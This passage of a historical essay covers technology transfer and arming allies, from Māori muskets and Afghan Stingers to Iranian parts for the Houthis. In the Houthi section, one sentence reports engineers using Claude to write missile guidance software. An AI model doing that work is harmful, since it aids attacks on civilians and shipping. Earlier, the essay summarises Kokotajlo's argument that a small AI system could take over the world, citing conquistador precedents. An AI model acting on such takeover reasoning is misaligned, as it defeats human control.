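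In what Camacho and colleagues call a "low-technology trap", the poorest countries stay behind because the leader has a reason to keep them there. Poor absorptive capacity widens the trap. If the laggard can absorb only enough technology to become half as productive as the leader, the cut-off rises from 12.5 to 26 percent. If it can't get beyond one-third of the leader's productivity, the leader never agrees. A better chance of peace shrinks the trap, and if peace were certain, the leader would have no reason to refuse.

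The laggard's resources also matter. When conflict is certain and the laggard has less than a third of the leader's resources, the leader won't transfer technology at any level of productivity. Almost every small state and armed group falls below that threshold when the leader is the United States or China. The model therefore predicts that the leader will refuse those it regards as possible enemies, but it gives no reason to refuse a small country with which peace is assured.

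Camacho and colleagues tested the theory using patents that inventors from one country registered in another between 1995 and 2018. They used these patents as a proxy for technology transfers, and sanctions as a proxy for the risk of conflict. Sanctions alone had no clear effect on transfers. But where sanctions were in place and the patents went from a leading country to a lagging one, doubling the gap in patents between the two was associated with about 6 percent fewer transfers. Doubling the lagging country's own patents, their measure of absorptive capacity, was associated with about 17 percent more.

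These patterns fit the model, and most of them held under other definitions of sanctions and of leading countries. The result for absorptive capacity was no longer statistically significant when comparing the top and bottom quarters of countries. Patents are also an imprecise measure of government decisions. Companies tend to register patents where they expect to trade, so some patents may be missing because of a lack of customers rather than government restrictions.

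The model also assumes only one supplier. A recipient that the United States turns down can download a Chinese AI model, and neither government can keep it in a low-technology trap without the other's help. The trap is more plausible for advanced chips, which few companies can make.

### Can a small force with a modest edge win?

Under the contest formula, a small force with slightly better technology would nearly always lose to a large one. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for the research group AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes three cases in which the small force won. He wrote it to argue that a small AI system could take over the world without an overwhelming advantage, but his cases apply equally to small human groups.

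Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the Aztec capital fell little more than two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor and ruled through him. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannons than he had.

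Kokotajlo thinks technology alone can't explain how Cortés conquered Mexico. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have done the same if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them well and left. He credits the experience in strategy and diplomacy that the invaders had gained in earlier conquests. This is also an argument about absorptive capacity, since the same weapons would have been much less useful to people without that experience.

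In the comments, Matthew Barnett replied that the main cause was disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which set off a civil war just before Pizarro arrived. By one estimate, smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the population within a few years. Many African societies were no better armed than the Aztecs and Incas, but Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, and Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century.

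Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, and that Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor and found local allies before smallpox struck. He argued that even after losing 90 percent of their people, the empires would have vastly outnumbered the invaders. Matthew Barnett objected that a society that loses that many people also loses its ability to organise, so its strength falls by much more than 90 percent. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories. He is not a historian. He also found Afonso by looking for another success, so the cases can't show how often small forces fail.

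The final assault on the Aztec capital suggests instead that the Spaniards' advantage mattered because they added it to one side of an existing conflict. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of his army, and the two sides may have been close to equal in size. Kokotajlo himself says the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy.

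A small group with better AI would probably need something similar, such as allies who supply people and territory, or an opponent already in disorder. Cortés's allies also took a risk. The Tlaxcalans joined his better-armed force to bring down the Aztecs and won, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties with the Tlaxcalans and ruled them too.

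## What happened when traders sold guns to rival Māori tribes?

From about 1806 to 1845, Māori tribes fought each other with European muskets in a series of raids, battles and sieges that historians call the Musket Wars. The crews of European and American ships sold the guns to almost any tribe that could pay. The first tribe to buy them in large numbers won a run of one-sided victories, mostly between 1818 and 1825. By the early 1830s most of its enemies had muskets too, and easy victories became rare.

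About 100,000 Māori lived in New Zealand before the wars, in independent tribes made up of smaller kin groups. The tribes already fought over land, insults and old killings. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, they fought in autumn, after storing food for the winter, and used hand weapons such as clubs. These earlier wars often caused relatively few deaths.

### The first muskets

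Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, got muskets before its rivals because it controlled the Bay of Islands, the most popular port for European ships. In 1807 or 1808, about 500 Ngāpuhi warriors marched against neighbouring tribes with a handful of muskets. *The Musket Wars*, a history programme from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, describes how Ngāti Whātua ambushed them at Moremonui as they settled down to a meal. Ngāti Whātua had only traditional weapons but overran the Ngāpuhi gunmen as they tried to reload. Hongi Hika, who later became Ngāpuhi's war leader, escaped by hiding in a swamp, but two of his brothers were killed.

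The guns were poorly made. According to *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997), a thesis on Māori use of firearms, most were "trade guns", which Birmingham gunmakers assembled cheaply for export, often from parts the army had rejected. Even the British army's standard musket was accurate only to about 75 metres and misfired about three times in ten, and trade guns misfired more often.

By 1818 Ngāpuhi was using such guns far more effectively. Hongi Hika and another chief, Te Morenga, led separate expeditions down the east coast that year and reportedly brought back some 2,000 captives. Te Morenga's 800 men had just 35 muskets. Their marksmen shot the opposing chiefs and best fighters, and the other defenders often fled. Bentley quotes a veteran of an 1819 raid who said his party had only four guns. The defenders climbed their towers to taunt the attackers, and when the first men were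 shot, the others thought a god was killing them. Ngāpuhi had gained absorptive capacity since Moremonui, but it also had the temporary advantage of fighting people who had never seen a gun.

### Hongi Hika's campaigns

In 1820 Hongi Hika travelled to England with the missionary Thomas Kendall to help compile a Māori dictionary. He was more interested in the guns in the Tower of London, according to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*. King George IV gave him presents, including a suit of armour. He kept the armour, but in Sydney on the way home in 1821 he traded most of the other gifts for 300 muskets, or as many as 500 by some accounts. Visitors estimated that the Bay of Islands had 500 muskets in 1820, and their estimates for 1821 ranged from 1,000 to 2,000.

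Hongi Hika attacked Ngāti Pāoa at Mauinaina, in what is now Auckland, later that year. Bentley estimates that his side had about 1,000 guns and Ngāti Pāoa had about 100. In 1822 he defeated the Waikato tribes at Mātakitaki, and in 1823 he defeated Te Arawa at Lake Rotorua, where the defenders reputedly had one musket. In 1825 he beat Ngāti Whātua, nearly two decades after Moremonui.

Superior firepower did not guarantee these victories. At Mauinaina and Rotorua the defenders charged, got too close for slow-loading guns to be much use, and forced Ngāpuhi to retreat. Hongi Hika then counter-attacked with a traditional wedge formation that split the enemy's ranks. His gunmen came out of the wedge to fire and went back into it when the enemy charged. Bentley believes this tactic saved Ngāpuhi from near defeat, even though Ngāpuhi had ten times as many guns as Ngāti Pāoa, and Te Arawa had almost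 none.

### What a musket cost

Keane, in *Musket wars*, an article in the official encyclopedia Te Ara, gives the highest potato price. The others come from Bentley.

| Place and date | Price of one musket |
|---|---|
| North Cape, 1813 | 8 pigs and 120 baskets of potatoes |
| New Zealand, 1820 | 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs |
| Bay of Islands, 1827 | 10 large pigs or 120 baskets of potatoes |
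| Kāwhia, 1832 | 784 pounds of dressed flax, for a better-quality gun |

Sellers made large profits. A Sydney customs account for January 1 to August 14, 1830, in *Historical Records of New Zealand*, lists muskets sent to New Zealand at about 28 shillings each and flax brought back at £25 a ton. In the early 1830s, a ton of flax cost two muskets at Hokianga, a northern harbour. A trader could therefore trade less than £3 worth of guns for £25 worth of flax, before paying for the ship and crew.

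Māori workers had to scrape flax by hand with shells. A musket cost half a ton of flax, and its ammunition could cost another half-ton, so a group with 100 fighting men might need 100 tons to arm them all. People neglected their own crops to produce flax. NZHistory reports that some Māori starved while others sold pork and potatoes to visiting ships.

New crops and captives made such purchases possible. Custom required men to grow kūmara, the traditional sweet potato, but women and slaves could grow the potatoes that Europeans had introduced. Potatoes also produced more food per hectare. Growing them left more men free to fight, and they could take the surplus on longer campaigns. Hongi Hika put his captives to work growing potatoes and dressing flax, which he exchanged for guns. He used the guns to take more captives, including another 2,000 in 1821.

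Tribes had to keep trading after they bought guns. *War, migration, and change*, published by New Zealand's national museum, Te Papa, notes that owners needed a steady supply of gunpowder and lead, and sometimes a European to repair the guns. The ships in the 1830 customs account carried 11,052 pounds of gunpowder, about five pounds for every new musket. Warriors could load pebbles instead of musket balls and take spare parts from broken guns, but they had no such substitute for powder. Bentley adds that traders preferred to sell poor guns because buyers would soon need replacements.

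### A trade that nobody controlled

Māori buyers depended on traders, but no single trader had much power over them because they could wait for the next ship. The missionaries under Hongi Hika's protection officially refused to sell him guns, although one of them, Kendall, was accused by a colleague of doing so for personal gain. The refusal angered Hongi Hika, but he kept protecting the missions, which attracted ships whose crews were more willing to sell guns.

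Governments had no more success. *New Zealand from 1810 to 1838*, a chapter of Arthur Thomson's 1859 history, records that the governor in Sydney feared bloodshed and tried to stop the trade. When he couldn't, he chartered ships in 1824 to keep it in government hands, but soon gave that up too. In *New South Wales, Government House, 22nd September, 1830*, a later governor, Darling, told London that American ships traded in New Zealand "free from restraint" and paid for supplies with muskets and ammunition. A British ban would have had little effect on them. The British weren't trying very hard in any case. In 1834 a Royal Navy ship, HMS *Buffalo*, traded 230 military guns to Ngāpuhi for a cargo of timber.

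In the 1830 account, guns and their accessories made up about 40 percent of the value of goods sent from Sydney to New Zealand. Using shipping records, Hepburn-Roper found in *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (2022) that traders exported more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand during the 1830s. That is roughly one for every four or five Māori alive in 1840, including women and children.

Access to guns depended mainly on having a harbour and something to sell. Thomson writes that inland tribes had to make peace with coastal ones to reach the ships. After losing a war with the Waikato tribes, the Ngāti Toa chief Te Rauparaha led his people from Kāwhia to the Kāpiti coast near Cook Strait, where he expected to find land and better opportunities to buy muskets.

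### How Ngāpuhi lost its lead

After Hongi Hika's victories, other tribes faced the same choice as in the contest example. Muskets were ruinously expensive, but being the only side without them was worse. Bentley estimates that by 1830, both Ngāpuhi and the alliance led by Ngāti Toa had a gun for every warrior. Ngāti Hauā and Ngāi Te Rangi were fully armed by 1831, and the Waikato tribes by 1832.

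Ngāpuhi began to lose battles. In 1828 a force that included Ngāti Pāoa, the tribe Hongi Hika had crushed at Mauinaina, defeated a Ngāpuhi war party. Ngāti Hauā and Ngāi Te Rangi beat another in 1831, and the Waikato tribes drove off a Ngāpuhi invasion in 1832.

Builders also redesigned the fort, or pā. Keane describes an outer fence that slowed attackers at close range while defenders in a trench behind a second fence fired through it. Later builders angled the fences so that defenders could shoot along them, and hung bundles of green flax to absorb bullets. These changes favoured defenders, so a well-armed tribe could no longer expect to overrun another quickly.

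The trader Joel Polack, writing in the 1830s, thought Māori had less to fear from each other now that nearly every free man had a gun. Thomson likewise argued that guns first spread war and then reduced it. Their explanation fits the timing, but other things also changed in those years. Hongi Hika died in 1828, and no successor could raise armies as large as his. NZHistory's *End of the wars* adds that tribal economies could no longer support fighting on this scale and that missionaries were gaining influence. European diseases were also weakening the tribes.

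Tribes also didn't become equally armed everywhere at the same time. Te Rauparaha used his guns and his trading base to conquer much of the northern and eastern South Island between about 1827 and 1831. He made less progress after the main southern tribe, Ngāi Tahu, got muskets. In late 1836 or early 1837, Ngāi Tahu killed the leader of the last northern war party to reach the far south and took his men prisoner.

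### The dead and the displaced

Nobody counted the dead, but Thomson put the number at 20,000 over 20 years, including indirect deaths, and Keane gives about the same figure. Other estimates go up to 40,000. The Otago Witness (1931) reported a speaker's estimate of 80,000, which is hard to believe given that Te Ara's *Māori population change* puts the population at barely 100,000 in 1769 and still 70,000 to 90,000 in 1840.

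In *Population changes, 1769–1840*, Pool and Kukutai estimate that war caused perhaps 700 deaths a year from 1810 to 1840, directly or indirectly, or 21,000 in all. This is close to Thomson's figure. They estimate 120,000 deaths from all causes in those years, so war would account for a little over a sixth, and they consider disease more important. Even the lower estimates of war deaths exceed the 18,000 New Zealanders who died in the First World War, when the country had more than ten times as many people.

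Tens of thousands more became captives or refugees. Bentley counts 40 major migrations, which emptied large areas by 1840. The wars also had lasting legal effects, because the colonial land court later fixed tribal boundaries as they stood in 1840, after the conquests.

Some of the refugees became invaders. Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama had moved south to the Wellington area from Taranaki, which the Waikato tribes had repeatedly attacked. In 1835 they seized a European ship and used it to reach the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. The Moriori who lived there had no guns and had long forbidden killing in war. The invaders killed at least a tenth of them and enslaved the survivors. Unlike Ngāti Pāoa and Ngāi Tahu, who had caught up in the arms race, the Moriori had no chance to do so.

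### How much did the muskets matter?

Ron Crosby's *The Musket Wars* (1999), the first full narrative of the conflict, treats muskets as central to it. The bookseller Unity Books describes the book as a story of tribes taking revenge with newly acquired guns, helped by the potatoes that fed their long-distance war parties.

Angela Ballara disagrees about the cause, arguing that Māori custom and existing quarrels would have produced these wars without muskets or Europeans, though muskets made the fighting more destructive. Hongi Hika's long pursuit of revenge for Moremonui supports her view, as does an 1819 battle between two groups within Ngāpuhi. Keane reports that both groups had access to muskets but fought with traditional weapons because they were close relatives and wanted to avoid heavy losses.

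James Belich suggested calling the conflicts the "Potato Wars". He and Ballara argue that potatoes contributed more to the slaughter than muskets did, because they let war parties travel farther and stay away longer. Matthew Wright also stresses economic change. According to a review of his *Guns and Utu* in NZ Books, he accepts that muskets mattered but denies that they were the only cause or that one explanation fits every war. The historian Tom Brooking doubts that muskets were much use in the heat of battle, according to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, but accepts that large numbers of them could guarantee success.

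These historians are partly explaining different things. Old quarrels can explain why tribes fought, and potatoes can explain how they fought so far from home. Neither explains well why Ngāpuhi won so often in the early 1820s, since its enemies had quarrels and potatoes too. Its advantage in muskets is a better explanation, especially as its victories largely stopped when other tribes armed. But that advantage nearly coincided with Hongi Hika's leadership, so their effects are hard to separate. The effects of potatoes and muskets are also hard to separate, because tribes bought muskets with potatoes.

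### Why Kamehameha kept his lead

In Hawaiʻi, foreign guns helped one chief gain control of all the islands. Kamehameha was one of several rival chiefs in 1790, when he acquired a small American ship, its cannon and two British sailors, John Young and Isaac Davis, who handled his cannon and trained his warriors. By 1795 he had conquered every major island except Kauaʻi, whose ruler accepted his authority in 1810.

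Kamehameha's main rivals also bought guns and hired foreign gunners, and both sides fired cannon in a sea battle in 1791. He was also lucky that a volcanic eruption killed part of an enemy army in 1790. But he kept his foreign advisers for life by giving them land and high rank, and one of them, John Young, became governor of the island of Hawaiʻi. Hongi Hika also had European help, but no comparable advisers commanding his guns.

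Kamehameha's actions after a victory probably mattered more. He took over the conquered islands, put his own followers in charge of the land and took control of trade with foreign ships, so the defeated chiefs could no longer trade food for guns. Hongi Hika usually went home with his captives and left the conquered land unoccupied. He also faced many more tribes, spread along a much longer coast. The survivors could retreat, then grow potatoes and dress flax to buy muskets of their own.

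## What happened when states armed rebel groups?

A foreign state can make a rebel group far more dangerous by arming it, as the United States did in Afghanistan and Iran has done in Yemen. It is much harder to show that the weapons decided a war. Sponsors have rarely been able to recover the weapons they supplied.

### The Stinger missile in Afghanistan

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 to support a communist government against guerrillas called the mujahideen. The guerrillas could avoid or ambush tank columns, but they had little defence against helicopters. They most feared the Mi-24, a heavily armoured helicopter that carried guided missiles, 128 rockets and a machine gun. *The Limits of Soviet Airpower* (Westermann, 1999) estimates that the Soviet helicopter force in Afghanistan peaked at about 600 in 1982.

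The United States was sending the mujahideen weapons through Pakistan and wanted to be able to deny it, so the CIA supplied a Soviet-made missile, the SA-7. Gunners had to fire it at an aircraft from behind, and Soviet crews learned to draw it away with flares. The British Blowpipe, which the gunner steered by hand, did worse. After a year, Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, had not confirmed a single kill with it, according to *The Cobra and the Mongoose* (Kunkle 2023).

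The American Stinger missile weighed about 35 pounds and needed no steering because it homed in on an aircraft's heat, from any direction and at up to 5.5 kilometres. The CIA resisted sending it, partly because Moscow might retaliate against Pakistan and partly because Soviet forces might capture one and learn how it worked. By 1985, though, a leak had already given Moscow the design. Under pressure from Congress, the Reagan administration agreed to send Stingers in 1986.

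The CIA shipped 300 Stinger missiles that year and 700 in 1987, according to Slate. They were a tiny part of the aid by weight. A thousand Stingers weighed less than 20 tons, and the *Cold War International History Project Bulletin, Issue 14/15* quotes a former CIA station chief's estimate that the United States and its partners were sending 60,000 tons of arms and equipment a year.

Pakistan refused to let American instructors in, so ISI officers took the Stinger course in the United States. They then taught the Afghans, about 20 at a time, in three weeks instead of the recommended four. Westermann points out that the hardest step in firing a Stinger was checking that the aircraft wasn't friendly, which the mujahideen could skip because they had no aircraft. On September 25, 1986, the first team to use the missile fired five and brought down three Mi-24 helicopters.

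Nobody knows how many aircraft the missiles destroyed after that. In December 1986 the State Department said the guerrillas were shooting down about one aircraft a day, counting all their weapons and not just the missiles (Ottaway, 1986, *Big Losses Of Soviet Planes Cited*). Leonard Leshuk, who ran a US-funded medical project in guerrilla areas, gave a much lower count in his 1989 analysis, *Stinger missiles in Afghanistan*.

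| Source | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| State Department, in Ottaway | All weapons, autumn 1986 | About one aircraft a day |
| ISI, in Kunkle | Stingers, September 1986 to August 1987 | About 140 hits from 187 missiles |
| Slate | Stingers, whole war | About 275 aircraft |
| Leshuk | Stingers, whole war | At most 150 aircraft from about 800 missiles |
| Official Russian count, in Kunkle | Soviet losses from all causes, whole war | 446 aircraft |

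At one aircraft a day, the guerrillas would have needed only 15 months to match the official Soviet losses for the entire war. The official count apparently excludes the Afghan government's own aircraft, but the daily rate still looks too high to have lasted long. The ISI's figures are more plausible, though not every aircraft hit was destroyed. Leshuk describes a "confirmed kill" based only on a journalist seeing a smoking helicopter descend behind a ridge. The ISI also wanted the missile deliveries to continue, and Kunkle reports that it kept as many as 200 of the missiles for itself.

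The effect on how pilots flew is less disputed. Jets flew above the missile's ceiling of about 10,000 feet, which made their bombing less accurate. Helicopters flew very low and took fewer risks, and doctors could no longer count on them to evacuate the wounded. In the winter of 1983–84, 80 percent of the 579 supply movements that Soviet scouts observed out of Pakistan took place at night. By early 1988, a journalist travelling with the mujahideen saw caravans moving freely by day.

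Soviet engineers fitted helicopters with better flares, infrared beacons and devices that spread the heat of the exhaust. According to Kunkle, the Stinger was most effective only until the summer of 1987, less than a year after it arrived. The countermeasures eventually brought the risk to helicopters back to about its earlier level.

### Did the Stinger make Moscow leave?

In 1988, a senior American official told the Los Angeles Times (*Terror Use of Afghan Rebel Missiles Feared*) that he doubted the Soviets would be leaving Afghanistan without the Stinger missile. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989. Congressman Charlie Wilson, quoted in The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth*, said the Stinger had made Soviet helicopters useless and forced the Russians to fight on foot.

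The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in a 1999 history of the Stinger missile that the Soviet leadership had already decided to withdraw from Afghanistan. Soviet records support much of his case. At a meeting of the ruling Politburo on October 17, 1985, almost a year before the first Stinger was fired, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a final decision on Afghanistan. He had told the Afghan leader that Moscow would help in future "with arms only, not troops", according to a National Security Archive guide to the documents.

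On November 13, 1986, seven weeks after the first Stinger attack, Gorbachev told the Politburo that all Soviet troops should leave Afghanistan within two years. In notes taken by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, published as *Politburo Session 13 November 1986*, speakers complained that the army couldn't seal the border, that the government had lost the peasants, and that the enemy returned to every place Soviet soldiers left. Nobody in the notes mentions the Stinger. Gorbachev referred to a policy agreed in October 1985, but complained that nothing had come of it.

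That complaint does not rule out that the missile had some influence, because the wish to leave had produced little in 13 months and the notes are not a full transcript. Westermann allows that early Stinger successes may have played some part in setting the deadline, but gives more weight to the long, costly war and to politics and the economy at home.

The air war had also begun to wind down before the missile arrived. Leshuk cites a Swedish aid group's survey in which 53 percent of farmers reported air attacks on their villages or farms in 1985, 38 percent in 1986 and 22 percent in 1987. If the Stinger had caused the decline, most of it should have come in 1987, because few missiles were in use before then. The Stinger probably made the last years of the war safer for the guerrillas and more expensive for Moscow, which was already looking for a way to withdraw.

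### The missiles that nobody returned

The CIA left distribution to the ISI. Many commanders hoarded their missiles for the fight over Kabul that they expected after the Soviet withdrawal, and owning one became a status symbol. In early 1987, Soviet special forces captured several in an ambush. Iran seized or bought at least a dozen the same year and displayed some in a parade.

American officials then tightened the rules and issued a new missile only after seeing proof that the recipient had fired the last one. This gave them some influence over groups that wanted more missiles, but no control over those already in the field. They also hoped that the batteries would run down. One source told the Los Angeles Times in 1988 that a battery lasted a year, but a Pentagon document that Kuperman obtained listed a battery life of at least ten years.

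After the war, the CIA tried to buy the missiles back. It first got $10 million, then asked for $55 million more in July 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans* (1993). The total was about twice what the roughly 1,000 missiles had cost. The United States had paid $25,000 to $30,000 for each, and black-market buyers were now paying $100,000 or more. Kuperman told Slate that the CIA offered so much that a seller could buy cheaper anti-aircraft missiles and have money left over.

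By the late 1990s an estimated 300 to 600 Stingers were still missing. In 2001, as American troops prepared to enter Afghanistan, US intelligence believed the Taliban had about 100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in '80s*. Others had reportedly reached rebels in Tajikistan, Chechnya and Algeria. By then, shoulder-fired missiles of all kinds had brought down 24 civilian aircraft and killed almost 600 people, but investigators could seldom establish that a particular missile was a Stinger.

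### How Iran moved from weapons to parts

When the Houthi movement took Yemen's capital in 2014, its most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles. It then seized the army's old Soviet and North Korean missiles, which had probably run out by mid-2017. Iran replaced them with its own designs, and the Houthis could soon strike Saudi Arabia. The Popular Science article *Iran built a guided missile in a drone's body* describes an early case in which Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, used captured parts to link the Houthis' Qasef-1 drone to Iran.

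The supply has since shifted toward components and raw materials. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* analysed more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures. Components and raw materials made up about 35 percent of recorded seizures in 2020, and more than 80 percent of the items seized in 2024 and 2025. Of all items documented between 2021 and 2025, 35 percent originated in China and 21 percent in Iran.

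Parts are easier to hide than a finished missile, because many have civilian uses and can be packed with ordinary cargo. Business Today's *How Chinese parts are helping Houthis build weapons inside Yemen* reports that a port official at Aden found what he took to be a complete missile structure spread over several containers. A UN panel's 2026 report, as summarised by the broadcaster i24NEWS, found that Houthi weapons contained batteries, satellite navigation units and flight controllers that anyone can buy. The embargo encouraged local production, because making parts at home was a way around it. At first, the workmanship was poor enough for UN investigators to recognise local assembly.

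Seizure figures include only what patrols intercept, so they may exaggerate the share of bulky goods and civilian parts. In more than a decade of war, patrols have captured only five ballistic missile motors, all in one shipment, although the Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles.

UN monitors say the Houthis now depend less on outside support, while Conflict Armament Research, in *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, finds that Iran still supplies them. The organization examined more than 800 parts seized in 2024 and 2025. Only 5 percent were made in Iran, but the labels matching parts to missiles used Iranian names, according to The National's *Houthis expanding weapons cache with drones and missiles from Iran* (2026). Iran evidently collects parts from many countries and sends them on as kits.

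Both findings can be right, because a group depends on its state sponsor more for some weapons than for others. The Houthis can build much of a drone from imported parts. They also make the bodies, fuel and explosives for their missiles, but according to the Century Foundation they still need Iran for the designs, motors and guidance systems. The engineers in northern Yemen were using Claude to write guidance software.

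These weapons gave the Houthis a reach that few armed movements have had. Between October 2023 and October 2025 the group carried out more than 115 complex attacks on ships and fired at targets in Israel up to 2,600 kilometres away. The United States bombed the group for about two months in 2025 before agreeing to a truce. By then, American forces had lost two fighter jets when warships manoeuvred under attack. The Houthis may also have shot down as many as 25 American drones during the conflict.

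### What happened when supply was interrupted

Air strikes, sanctions and naval patrols have hindered but not stopped Iran's supply of arms to the Houthis. When authorities close one route, the organisers move to another. In June 2025 a Yemeni force captured about 750 tonnes of arms and materials on one boat, whose crew reportedly said it had made the trip 12 times in 18 months.

Iran can also send people. The United States told the UN Security Council that a flight on July 3, 2026, had carried Iranian drone and missile specialists to Yemen, according to the Greek news site Sofokleous10. By November, the Houthis were on the offensive inside Yemen and attacking Saudi Arabia. In response, the Council moved to restrict civilian parts and chemicals and intends to finalize the measures by January 11, 2027, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone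 and missile production*.

Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran's Revolutionary Guards founded in 1982, suffered much more. Its weapons had come overland through Syria until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Two wars with Israel since 2024 have also killed thousands of its members and destroyed much of its arsenal. A defence analyst quoted in The Media Line's *After Assad, Hezbollah's Empire in Syria Shrinks to Cells* said that losing the Syrian route was turning Hezbollah from an organised army into something closer to a network that depends on smuggling.

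Hezbollah has adapted by turning to cheaper weapons. Israel National News' *Hezbollah continuing to arm itself with explosive drones* linked the group's growing drone stock to civilian drones bought in China. That report relied partly on media close to Hezbollah, which have reason to exaggerate. But Lebanese security sources gave Reuters a similar account in October 2026, published in the Times of Israel as *Hezbollah rearming for possible renewed conflict with Israel, Lebanese sources say*. They said Iran had sent tens of millions of dollars for military purposes and the group was making drones and buying explosives, though it had not fully restored its stocks or its forces. Losing the land route did more lasting damage to its supply of large missiles, which are hard to smuggle, than to its supply of drones.

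### What the statistics show

Outside support for rebels is common. In a 2001 RAND study, *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, Byman and colleagues judged that state support had played a major role in 44 of 74 insurgencies active after the Cold War. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research centre, has data on which outsiders supported each side in armed conflicts from 1975 to 2017, and in what form.

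Regan (2002) found that outside interventions tended to prolong wars. He studied 150 conflicts between 1945 and 1999, 101 of which involved outside intervention on one side or both, and estimated how each intervention changed the chance that a war would end in a given month.

Yet Balch-Lindsay, Enterline and Joyce (2008) studied 213 civil wars from 1816 to 1997 and found that support for one side shortened the time until that side won. They treated a government victory, a rebel victory and a settlement as separate outcomes, while Regan asked only whether the war ended. Both results can be true if aid helps some rebels win sooner and lets others who would otherwise have lost keep fighting.

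The type of aid matters too. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017) found in UCDP data that wars were less likely to end when rebels received money and weapons, which rebels can use in many ways. They argue that a government can't tell how much stronger such aid has made the rebels, so the two sides find it harder to agree on terms.

*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010), another RAND study, compared 89 insurgencies. In those with a clear winner, rebels with a state sponsor won about twice as often as they lost. Rebels whose sponsor withdrew usually lost. But these are simple comparisons, and a sponsor may withdraw because the rebels are already losing.

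Sponsors also choose whom to back, which makes all these results hard to interpret. Suppose foreign aid has no effect, and that 50 strong groups each have a 30 percent chance of winning and 50 weak ones a 10 percent chance. If sponsors back 40 of the strong groups and 10 of the weak ones, the backed groups will win 26 percent of the time and the others 14 percent, so aid will appear to have nearly doubled the chance of victory.

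Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham (2011) compared rebel groups with and without foreign support and found that moderately strong groups were the most likely to receive it. Very weak groups offer a sponsor little, and very strong ones don't need to accept help and the conditions attached to it. Aid can therefore look more effective than it is because the weakest groups tend not to receive it, or less effective because the strongest tend not to either.

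Researchers try to correct for this by comparing groups of similar strength. But the usual measures of strength are coarse, and a group may be strong because it has already received aid. There is good evidence that outside support keeps rebels fighting, but estimates of how much it raises their chance of winning are much less reliable.

### Why sponsors lose control

Salehyan and his co-authors treat a sponsor as an employer who can't watch the employee at work. The United States had an extreme version of this problem because it kept Americans out of Afghanistan, for fear that the Soviets would capture one, and relied on Pakistan's reports. A review in a CIA journal, *Afghan Napoleon and Swords of Lightning* (2022), notes that Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, was interested in choosing which Afghan faction would win. Washington wanted to hurt the Soviet Union, Pakistan wanted a friendly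 government in Kabul, and many commanders wanted to survive the next war.

Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014) found that rebels with several state sponsors were more likely to abuse civilians, apparently because no single sponsor could restrain them. Groups sponsored by democracies with strong human rights lobbies were less likely to abuse civilians.

Hezbollah and the Houthis, both clients of Iran, responded very differently when it was attacked. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Hezbollah opened fire on March 2, which brought on an Israeli offensive that killed more than 4,000 people in Lebanon. The Houthis waited a month, then launched a few drones and missiles at Israel and left commercial shipping alone, according to the Long War Journal's *Houthis portray steadfast support for Iran, reportedly consider Red Sea toll* (2026). The Houthis have also reportedly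 sold surplus rifles in Somalia for a profit.

A sponsor influences a group mainly by threatening to stop supplying it, and this threat is weaker when the group has large stocks or other sellers. Unlike the Māori tribes, who could buy muskets from almost any passing ship, the mujahideen could get Stingers only from the United States. But those who already had enough for their own plans could ignore American wishes. Iran can still withhold the motors and guidance systems that the Houthis need for long-range missiles. It has much less influence over their drone supply, because the Houthis can order most of the parts from China themselves.

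## Did past export controls keep technology from those they targeted?

Export controls try to stop weapons and technology from being handed over, since a sponsor can seldom get weapons back afterward. The United States has used them on nuclear technology, supercomputers and encryption, with very different results. Nuclear controls still hinder states that want nuclear weapons. Supercomputer controls worked for decades, until ordinary computers became fast enough to replace the restricted ones. Encryption controls kept strong encryption from most ordinary users until about 2000, but people determined to get it still could.

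Past export controls had different results partly because they differed in what the government controlled, whether the target could make it alone, who else would supply it, and how the control ended.

### Nuclear technology

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more states might get nuclear weapons within a decade. Knox and Squassoni (2021) count only nine nuclear-armed states today. Dalton (2026) calls efforts to limit the spread remarkably effective, with exceptions such as Israel, India and Pakistan. But those efforts also included security alliances and international institutions, so the low number doesn't show how much technology controls contributed.

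Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, used records on 156 states from 1945 to 2000 to estimate how outside help affected a state's chances of acquiring nuclear weapons. He counted help as "sensitive" if a state received assistance with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or assistance with a plant that could produce such material. Twelve states had received sensitive help. He estimated that it made a state about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year, or about four times as likely when he looked only at the 18 states that had weapons programs. The second figure is fairer because it compares states that all wanted the bomb.

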